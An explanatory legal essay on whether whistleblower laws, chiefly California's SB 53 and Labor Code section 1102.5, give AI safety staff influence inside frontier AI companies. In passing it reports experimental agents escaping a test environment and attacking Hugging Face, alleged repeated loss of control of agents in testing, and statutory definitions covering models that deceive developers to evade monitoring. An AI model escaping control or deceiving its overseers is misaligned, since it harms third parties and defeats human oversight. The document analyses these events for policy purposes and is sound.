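# Do whistleblower laws give AI safety staff more influence inside their companies?

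## What whistleblower protection is, and why AI safety staff lacked it

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, such laws cover federal employees, staff of listed companies who report fraud, railroad workers and other groups. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some of the people who assess risk at companies that train the most advanced AI models. Several bills in Congress would go further.

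The usual argument for whistleblower laws is that they help regulators get information. Employees see problems before regulators do, and more of them come forward when they cannot be fired for it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, describes AI whistleblower laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority". But a right to report danger might also change what a company decides, even if nobody ever reports anything. An executive who knows that a safety researcher can lawfully take a concern to the state may listen more carefully when the researcher raises it internally. It is harder to tell whether this happens than whether regulators learn more, because there is little evidence when a company makes a concession and no report follows.

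Employment in nearly all of the United States is at will by default, which means that either the employer or the worker may end it at any time without showing good cause. A company that dislikes a researcher's memo can therefore fire the researcher for writing it, unless a statute, a contract or a court doctrine prohibits the dismissal.

Whistleblower laws make exceptions to that default by banning retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm that an employer inflicts because of a report the law protects. *Whistleblower Retaliation*, a U.S. Office of Special Counsel leaflet for federal employees, gives the example of a supervisor who has someone moved to another part of the country for reporting safety violations. The U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes, lists the measures forbidden against federal employees. They range from poor performance evaluations to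 orders for psychiatric testing, and include any other significant change in duties or working conditions. A ban on dismissal alone would do little for a researcher whose manager can give the project to somebody else.

### The four parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to specify who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what remedy they get if the employer retaliates. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* identifies the first three as the choices that make these laws hard to design. A report is a protected disclosure only if it meets all the law's conditions. Otherwise, the reporter has no more protection than at-will employment provides, however true or alarming the report is.

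The main dispute over whom to protect concerns people other than ordinary employees. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor commissioned, that covering contractors and other third parties may strengthen accountability but obliges companies to build more reporting channels. Covering third parties has some practical importance in AI because outside testers often learn about a model's dangers at the same time as staff do. The permitted recipients of a report range from a supervisor to a government agency or a legislature, but often don't include journalists.

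An employee who proves retaliation usually gets money, their old job back, or both. A court can make the company rehire the person who gave the warning, but whistleblower law does not generally let it make the company act on the warning. Any influence over the underlying decision has to come indirectly, from the trouble that a report or a lawsuit would cause.

### Reasonable belief and the contributing-factor test

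How much a protected employee can rely on the law depends on two rules of proof, and a case against the bank UBS shows both. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at UBS. Securities regulations required him to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent and reflected his own views. Two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to write reports that suited their business. Murray told his supervisor, who warned him not to alienate the desk and later recommended his removal, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS fired him, and he sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud.

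Murray did not have to prove that the traders had broken the law, because Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of what an employee reasonably believes to be fraud or a securities violation. Under the fuller definition in the statute for federal employees, a belief is reasonable if, given the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion. An employee can therefore be mistaken and still be protected, but a sincere belief without evidence is not enough.

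Murray also did not have to prove that his supervisor bore him any ill will. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Under the contributing-factor test, Murray needed to show only that his report played some part in the dismissal. UBS then had to prove "by clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired him anyway. The justices sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Murray's own claim succeeded.

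Placing the burden on the employer matters because employers usually have another explanation for their actions, such as a shrinking team, a change in priorities, or a reviewer who found the employee difficult to work with. An employee who had to disprove these explanations while the company held the relevant emails would often lose. The U.S. Supreme Court has acknowledged that the test is meant to favour employees, but it applies only where a legislature has adopted it.

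### Dangers that break no law

No general federal whistleblower statute protects private-sector workers. According to LawAI, they have a patchwork of federal laws for particular industries, such as railroads and food processing, and state laws of varying strength. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but employees can seldom predict how a judge will apply that doctrine.

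Most of this patchwork protects reports of illegality, because the public's interest in seeing its laws enforced is thought to justify some interference with an employer's freedom to choose its staff. The focus on illegality also helps courts filter complaints. Many employees think management is making a terrible mistake, and judges don't want to decide which of them are right about business strategy. Judges have a firmer basis for a decision when an employee can point to a rule the company seems to have broken.

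Protecting only reports of lawbreaking works tolerably well in a heavily regulated industry, but in AI it excludes much of what safety staff worry about. Before SB 53, the most important statute for them was section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in the state. It is a strong law of its kind. It covers public and private employees, and it protects reports of violations of any federal, state or local law or regulation, whether made to the government or inside the company. But the employee must at least have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

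LawAI illustrates the gap with a hypothetical company. The company's own tests show that its new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but the company releases it anyway. Section 1102.5 protects a tester who takes those results to the government only if the release broke a law, and the release may well have been legal.

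*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a less clear case, in which a model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could circumvent, and it publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might be able to prove some charge after a disaster, but the employee has to decide whether to speak beforehand, when the illegality is "at the very least highly uncertain". The false statements help the employee somewhat. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems, so a tester could frame the report as one about deception. Oddly, this means that a company that releases a dangerous model and lies about it faces more protected reporting than one that releases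 the same model and says nothing.

Bommasani and colleagues observe that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may clearly pose a risk without violating any existing law. They wrote before SB 53, which changed this for the largest developers.

Trade secret law also ties protection to suspected illegality. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an employee who reveals a trade secret has immunity if they disclose it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Test results on an unreleased model may well be trade secrets, and an employee who reports them because they are frightening, without suspecting a violation of law, falls outside that immunity. Broad nondisclosure agreements also deter disclosure, and the exit agreements that OpenAI pressed on departing staff became a public controversy in 2024. Soon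 afterwards, current and former AI company employees complained in the "Right to Warn" letter that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity".

Legislators have had an alternative for decades in the law covering federal employees, who may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as violations of law. The U.S. Code also addresses the worry about second-guessing management: a complaint about a policy decision within an official's lawful discretion does not count as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a violation, serious mismanagement or a danger of this kind. Public-sector protections can sometimes cover government contractors' staff too, as Bommasani and colleagues note, but most people who build frontier models work for private companies on private projects.

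New York extends the danger standard to private employers. The New York Appellate Division's *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003) restated the old rule that an employee had to prove an actual violation of law and show that it created a substantial and specific danger. The legislature has since loosened both requirements, so a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger is now enough. The change took effect on 26 January 2022, the date on the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*.

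The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who "discloses, or threatens to disclose" the danger to a supervisor or a public body, and one who objects to the activity or refuses to take part in it. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. There are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. The statute thus creates a period when the company knows about the complaint, the government does not, and the employee may lawfully mention going to a public body.

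Its enforcement terms are less generous. Section 740 has no contributing-factor test, and employers have a defence if they punished the employee on grounds other than the protected conduct. The civil penalty cannot exceed $10,000, a trivial sum for a large AI company, although courts may also order reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful, malicious or wanton violations, punitive damages.

New York and Illinois both depart from the illegality model, although *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats New York as the only state that does. The Illinois statute, which LawAI recommends as a template for AI legislation, covers any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. Neither state's law closes the gap in California's protections.

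How well the danger standard suits AI is debatable. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Bullock and Arnold, discussing a federal bill that uses the same phrase, expect it to exclude fears of "highly speculative future harms". Much AI safety work concerns such harms, including a capability that might appear in the next model or a small chance of an enormous loss. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a proposal for a hypothetical government-run AI programme, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. That standard would suit AI better, but it would also protect many disclosures based on guesswork.

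### Safety staff, leverage and weak wider regulation

Safety staff are employees of an AI company who work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its models. Some test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, some build safeguards, and others study whether models behave as their developers intend. They usually try to influence concrete decisions, such as whether to delay a release, test for another two weeks, or adopt a stricter filter that will annoy paying customers.

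Formally, safety staff can usually only advise on these decisions. Executives and boards make them, and no US statute requires the safety team to approve a release. A company can promise in its own policy to hold a model back until certain tests are complete, and some of these promises do constrain decisions inside the company. But management wrote the policy and generally decides whether the tests were good enough and when to revise it.

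AI safety staff also report danger as part of their ordinary job, which creates a separate legal difficulty. Under the U.S. Code, a federal employee whose principal function is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, and who makes a disclosure in the normal course of that work, has to show that a manager acted in reprisal for it. The requirement is understandable, because if every routine finding counted as whistleblowing, any later dispute over a promotion could end in court. A similar requirement would be a heavy burden for AI safety staff. New York's law avoids the problem by protecting employees whether or not their conduct falls within their job duties.

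Leverage is the ability to change a company's decision because refusing would harm the company. A team lead who can ask for two more weeks has a voice. The lead also has leverage if a refusal might lead to a resignation, an investigation or an embarrassing story, because the executive then has to weigh that risk against the drawbacks of a delay.

How much this matters depends on what the recipient of a report can do with it, and in December 2026 the recipient can usually do little. Merken and Scarcella explain that no single federal law is aimed at frontier AI developers, and that there is no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Existing rules cover only limited cases. A listed company, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. In a September letter to Senate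 leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories asked for mandatory standards, arguing that the companies' recent transparency commitments are "ultimately only voluntary" (ARI, 2026).

The federal government is somewhat stricter in practice than in law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that a bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. White House pressure can delay a product, but Congress has enacted no safety standard that a model must meet, and the bills that would lead to one are pending.

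The binding rules specific to frontier AI come from a few states and mainly concern transparency. California requires AI companies with revenue above $500 million to disclose how they assess catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents of critical harm within 72 hours of discovery, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). The state's attorney general, who will enforce the act, has already invited AI workers to submit confidential or anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

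Here, "weak wider regulation" means this combination of state transparency duties, voluntary federal commitments and no binding federal safety standard. Under these conditions, a company that overrules its safety staff risks an inquiry, a fine for poor disclosure or bad publicity, but seldom a legal order to stop. The transparency duties slightly narrow the gap in whistleblower protection for dangers that break no law. Once a company must report an incident, hiding it is illegal, so an employee who exposes the concealment is reporting a violation of law.

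## What California's SB 53 gives safety staff

SB 53 added a short chapter to California's Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2, that lets some employees report dangers that break no law. The chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). SB 53 also imposed transparency duties on AI developers. Section 1102.5 already protected every employee who reports a violation of law, so employees can safely report breaches of these new duties. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

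### Reporting a catastrophic risk

Section 1107.1 bans retaliation by any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The ban protects only covered employees, whom section 1107 defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

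A critical safety incident can take four forms. In the first, someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), causing injury or property loss. In the second, a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. In the third, a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The fourth form excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

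It is unclear how many people count as responsible for such risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone who works on information security could qualify, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide. Until then, a product manager who sees the last round of tests being cut to meet a launch date can't be sure of qualifying.

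A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk is long. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

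- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes dangers from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

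These conditions leave out some very serious harms. LawAI notes that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times and still not meet the single-incident rule. A cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. LawAI also calls the threshold of more than 50 casualties unprecedented, since New York's danger standard can cover serious harm to one person. The threshold is especially awkward for safety staff, because a tester usually knows that a model can do something alarming but has much less idea how many people would be hurt if somebody used that capability.

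Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Unlike New York's law, it does not require the employee to tell a supervisor before going to the government. It does not protect disclosure to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

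LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, both doubt that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Luskin adds that "Attorney General" might mean either California's or the U.S. Attorney General. This ambiguity is probably harmless, because the U.S. Attorney General would be a federal authority and section 1107.1 expressly lets covered employees use the whistleblower hotline that California's Attorney General runs.

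The main prohibition is also oddly worded. Read literally, it forbids a developer from adopting or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that prevents disclosure or "retaliates against a covered employee for disclosing". A company could argue that this doesn't cover a one-off dismissal made under no particular rule. The argument will probably fail, because later subsections plainly presuppose that an employee can sue over an individual act of retaliation, and courts must construe the act liberally. But employees still face some risk until a court rejects it.

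### Contracts, the internal channel and injunctions

Section 1107.1 also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from taking a protected concern to any of the permitted recipients. The developer may not enter into a contract that blocks reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5 either. A nondisclosure agreement can still restrict what the employee tells anyone else, including friends at other AI companies.

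Developers must also tell employees about their rights. A developer can satisfy this duty by displaying a notice at work and giving an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. The notice itself may give safety staff some influence, because the company has to tell them in writing that they can report concerns to the state.

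The provision aimed most directly at internal decisions applies only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must run a reasonable internal process that lets covered employees anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director the employee has accused.

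Quarterly updates to directors get a concern past a line manager who would rather not pass it on. Directors who receive it cannot later say that nobody told them, which could matter a good deal in a lawsuit after an accident. But a quarterly schedule suits slow-moving problems better than launches. If an employee files a report soon after one update, the directors may not see it for almost three months, by which time the model could be on sale. Section 1107.1 also does not require directors to act on a report.

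LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but thinly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished them. LawAI adds that companies can probably work out who wrote many of the reports, since few employees are covered and the law does not forbid companies to try.

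If a company retaliates, the employee's position in court is fairly strong. Section 1107.1 adopts the contributing-factor test, which places a heavy burden of proof on the employer. If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay their attorney's fees.

The employee can also ask for an injunction before trial, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. In deciding whether temporary relief is just and proper, the court must consider how a refusal would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. Such an injunction can't delay a model's release, but it can keep a researcher in the job. That may protect the researcher's influence inside the company more than damages would, because someone who wins back pay after three years has long been absent from the meetings where people make decisions.

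### How section 1102.5 reaches broken safety promises

Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code contains SB 53's transparency duties. A large frontier developer must publish, "implement" and "comply with" a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and reviews its assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

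The chapter also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Before 2026, a company could usually skip a test it had promised to run without breaking the law. A large developer that does so now violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe it happened.

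| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Every employee |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Any violation of federal, state or local law, including SB 53 |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered employee with authority to act | Any government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, an employee with authority to act, or a public body holding an inquiry |
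| Reports that are part of the job | Not mentioned | Expressly protected |

Two California Supreme Court decisions make section 1102.5 easier to use. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a sales representative said his supervisor had told him to mistint slow-selling paint so the company would not have to buy it back. He reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing his sales figures. Some courts had required employees in such cases to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The state supreme court held that the contributing-factor test applies instead, and SB 53 repeats that test nearly word for word.

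In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bartender complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. The owner fired the bartender and threatened to call the immigration authorities. A lower court thought the complaint was not a disclosure, since the owner already knew about the wages. The state supreme court held that a report can count as a disclosure even if its recipient already knows of the violation. This matters to safety staff, who often have to object to a shortcut in front of the manager who approved it. SB 53 also uses the word "disclosing", so a court would probably read it the same way.

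Section 1102.5 also protects safety staff's routine reports, because it covers a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. Section 1107.1 has no such clause, and a company might argue that the legislature left it out on purpose. Federal courts once split over a similar question about nuclear inspectors. But section 1107.1 covers only people responsible for risk, so excluding what they report in the course of their work would leave it protecting very little.

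For most disputes, section 1102.5 looks more useful than the catastrophic-risk clause. It covers engineers as well as safety researchers, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate casualties. The evidence will often be in documents, such as a framework that commits the company to an evaluation and a test log showing that nobody ran it. A large developer can also be penalized for a proven breach, but may face no penalty for releasing a frightening model.

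Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". An outside group has to build such a case largely from what the company publishes, but an employee may know which safeguards were running on the day of release, and can now tell the Attorney General under the protection of section 1102.5.

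Companies write their own frameworks, which weakens this route. SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover but not the standards it must meet, and a vague promise, such as to consider appropriate safeguards, is very hard to break. A company can also weaken a framework that has become inconvenient if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the framework's commitments determine what staff can later report as a violation, safety staff who help draft it have a reason to insist on specific ones, and management has a reason to resist.

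SB 53's duty to report incidents gives employees limited help because it generally applies only to incidents that cause actual harm of a listed kind, such as death or bodily injury. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An employee who reported the attack to the state could not have cited the company's failure to report it as a violation, and would have needed a different one, such as a misleading public statement about the company's safeguards.

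### Three reports worked through the text

Suppose a biosecurity tester finds that a new model's safeguards are easy to bypass, and that the model can then guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company plans to release the model anyway, and the tester sends the results to the Attorney General. LawAI used a similar hypothetical to show the gap in the older law.

The tester is almost certainly a covered employee, because the tester's job is to assess this risk. Help with a biological weapon is on the list, and one release of a pathogen could easily harm more than 50 people. The main question is whether the tester has reasonable cause to believe that the model provides help that the internet does not. A comparison of novices using the model with novices using a search engine would be good evidence. If it shows no difference, the danger falls under the exclusion for publicly accessible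 information. If the novices using the model do better, section 1107.1 protects the report, even though the release is legal and the tester never warned a supervisor.

In the next example, an infrastructure engineer at a large frontier developer reads a published statement that the company completed every evaluation in its framework before launch. The engineer ran the computing jobs, knows that one evaluation never finished, and emails a superior to say so. SB 53 forbids materially misleading claims about compliance with the framework. The engineer may well not be a covered employee, but section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a person with authority over them.

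The company may argue that whoever wrote the statement honestly believed it, which may mean there was no violation, but the engineer needs only reasonable cause to think there was one. Under *Kolla's*, the engineer's report is protected even though the superior already knew about the unfinished evaluation. If the engineer's next performance review is unexpectedly bad, the company will have to explain it under the test from *Lawson*.

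In the last report, a safety researcher worries that management is misreading some alarming results and gives them, without permission, to a friend at an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests the company's models. Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 covers this disclosure, because a private evaluator is not a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. This is so even if the researcher is right about the results and the evaluator is the body best able to interpret them. The company can dismiss the researcher and enforce the nondisclosure agreement. It could have done neither if the researcher had sent the same file to the Attorney General with the same grounds for concern.

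Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law also does not protect outside evaluators who take a concern to the company's board or to a regulator, and that nondisclosure agreements can prohibit both. An evaluator that has signed such an agreement may be unable to report a concern on a researcher's behalf.

### What the drafts lost

The law Newsom signed is much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the earlier bill would have required developers to have safety protocols before training a model, including the ability to shut it down completely, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance. Above all, the bill would have prohibited the release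 of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the Attorney General could have sought an injunction.

Under that prohibition in SB 1047, a researcher with evidence that a model was unreasonably dangerous would have been reporting a violation of law to an official who could seek a court order against it. Under SB 53, the same researcher may be reporting a lawful release. SB 1047 would also have protected more people. According to San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, it would have covered contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees.

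Earlier versions of SB 53 had some of that breadth. In July 2025, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described protections for "employees and contractors". Most of the cuts came between 2 and 5 September, a few days before the final votes. The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower chapter, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and limited several kinds of critical safety incident to cases in which harm had occurred.

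Removing contractors from the law's protections could affect many of the people who find problems. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Some long-term contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really employees, but few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

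San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the end-of-session rush, and the legislature withheld any direct communications with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, defended narrowing the protections. Gandhi told the newspaper that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously.

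The concern about trade secrets is legitimate, but removing contractors was a crude way to address it. SB 53 already limits external reports to government bodies, exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. Under those rules, a contractor who reported to the Attorney General would pose little more risk to trade secrets than an employee who did the same.

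### What a report can cost the company

SB 53 did not change the $10,000 penalty for retaliation in section 1102.5. A large developer that breaks its framework, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, the retaliation penalty is 0.002% of a year's revenue and the maximum penalty for one of these violations is 0.2%. The larger penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

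LawAI rightly calls the $10,000 figure meagre, but notes that a lawsuit by the employee could deter a company more. Luskin is less confident about those suits because SB 53 does not spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. It also lets companies send disputes to private arbitration, which the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not allow. Section 1107.1 partly makes up for these gaps by preserving every remedy available under other laws, and Luskin acknowledges that California employees can already sue for wrongful discharge when a dismissal offends public policy. The gaps will probably make cases slower and more expensive rather than leave employees without compensation.

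For employees' leverage, arbitration deserves more attention than the size of the penalty. A frontier company can afford almost any award to one employee. A public trial in which the employee's lawyers read out internal messages about a model's dangers would be harder for the company to withstand, and arbitration usually prevents such a trial.

Officials may have little power to act on a report of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 lets the Attorney General or California's Office of Emergency Services pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but does not require anyone to investigate them. LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established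 jurisdiction over such dangers. If a company's lawyers agree, a threat to report a dangerous but lawful release should not worry them much.

Events in 2026 suggest that Attorney General Rob Bonta can do more than this implies. His office opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack. It then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and not specific to AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies.

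An official can go to court without a dedicated AI safety standard by arguing that a danger is a nuisance or that a reassuring statement is an unfair business practice. However, this suit followed an actual attack on another company. It is much less certain that a judge would restrain a release because a tester expected harm, and no judge has yet ruled on the state's theory, even in this case.

The complaint also shows why insiders' information is valuable to the state. It alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. An employee with the incident log could supply the missing details. Executives who know this have some reason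 to keep such an employee content, whatever they think of the employee's advice.

Companies have a limited duty to disclose information, which requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state summaries that cover internal use. But Ganz and Koch note that, before harm occurs, companies don't have to report the specifics of a risk or act on one that seems likely to happen. They think this leaves the heaviest responsibility with individual employees, who may lose their careers by fulfilling it. This is a serious objection to the law as a safety measure. The limited disclosure duty also means that a safety researcher may have information that the state would very much want and that no one else will provide.

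California may not be able to understand what it is told. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office announced it was hiring an AI expert, and they hope SB 53 will force the state to build expertise it has lacked.

### Is the protection an illusion?

Critics of SB 53 argue that its whistleblower protections are largely illusory. San Francisco Public Press writes that the law's dense drafting "creates a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". By its reading, the law protects employees only when a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or when they predict a disaster large enough to meet the law's definition. It compared SB 53 with whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads and judged it the weakest on every measure.

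The newspaper is right about the excluded contractors and the high threshold, but it goes too far in saying that employees who speak before any harm occurs have no protection. The requirement of actual injury is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee and what the company must report. Section 1107.1 separately protects reports of danger from a foreseeable risk, and the biosecurity tester could rely on it before anyone was hurt. The employee's prediction doesn't have to be correct, since reasonable cause is enough. The newspaper also gives little weight to section 1102.5, which lets the excluded employees, though not the excluded contractors, report a breach of the transparency rules.

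Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter without charge, worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't tell what SB 53 protects. He would have preferred a good-faith standard, which depends on whether the employee sincerely believes the report, something an engineer can judge without a lawyer.

A good-faith standard would also protect sincere but unfounded reports, which is presumably why SB 53 uses it only for the internal channel. LawAI considers reasonable cause a standard that generally favours whistleblowers. Replacing it with good faith might help less than Lessig hopes, because an employee would still have to believe that more than 50 people could be hurt in a single incident. Lowering or removing that number would do more to make the protection predictable.

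Industry groups criticized the same clause from the opposite position. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association told the Assembly committee that SB 53 needlessly rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry". They said existing law was clear because it concerned illegal acts, whereas people in research and development often disagree about what is risky. Without a clear line, they argued, neither companies nor employees would know which activities someone could report.

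The trade groups have a point about clarity, much the same one Lessig makes. But their bright line would reopen the gap that SB 53 was meant to narrow, in protection for staff who report dangers that break no law. Their letter also claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial dangers to public health, but that act concerns fraud and securities violations, as Trevor Murray's case against UBS showed. Not all the companies agreed with the trade groups. Anthropic supported SB 53 and listed its "clear whistleblower protections" among its reasons.

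LawAI concludes that SB 53 greatly improves California's AI safety law but achieves "only partial success" in protecting whistleblowers. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's hotline, and the Attorney General must keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review of a call, according to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law. LawAI's complaint that the channels for reporting to the state carry no confidentiality requirement therefore needs a small correction, though employees' protection after the initial review is less clear.

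A less noticed limit of SB 53 is that staff on military projects may have considerably weaker rights than colleagues who test the commercial version of the same model. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. San Francisco Public Press notes that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

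### The law in use by December 2026

SB 53 creates no public register of frontier developers, and companies do not always publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. By late 2026 Google and Anthropic are generally considered covered too. The revenue test includes affiliates, so xAI has probably become a large developer since SpaceX made it a subsidiary, which would require it to publish a framework and set up an anonymous channel. The definitions may also change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027.

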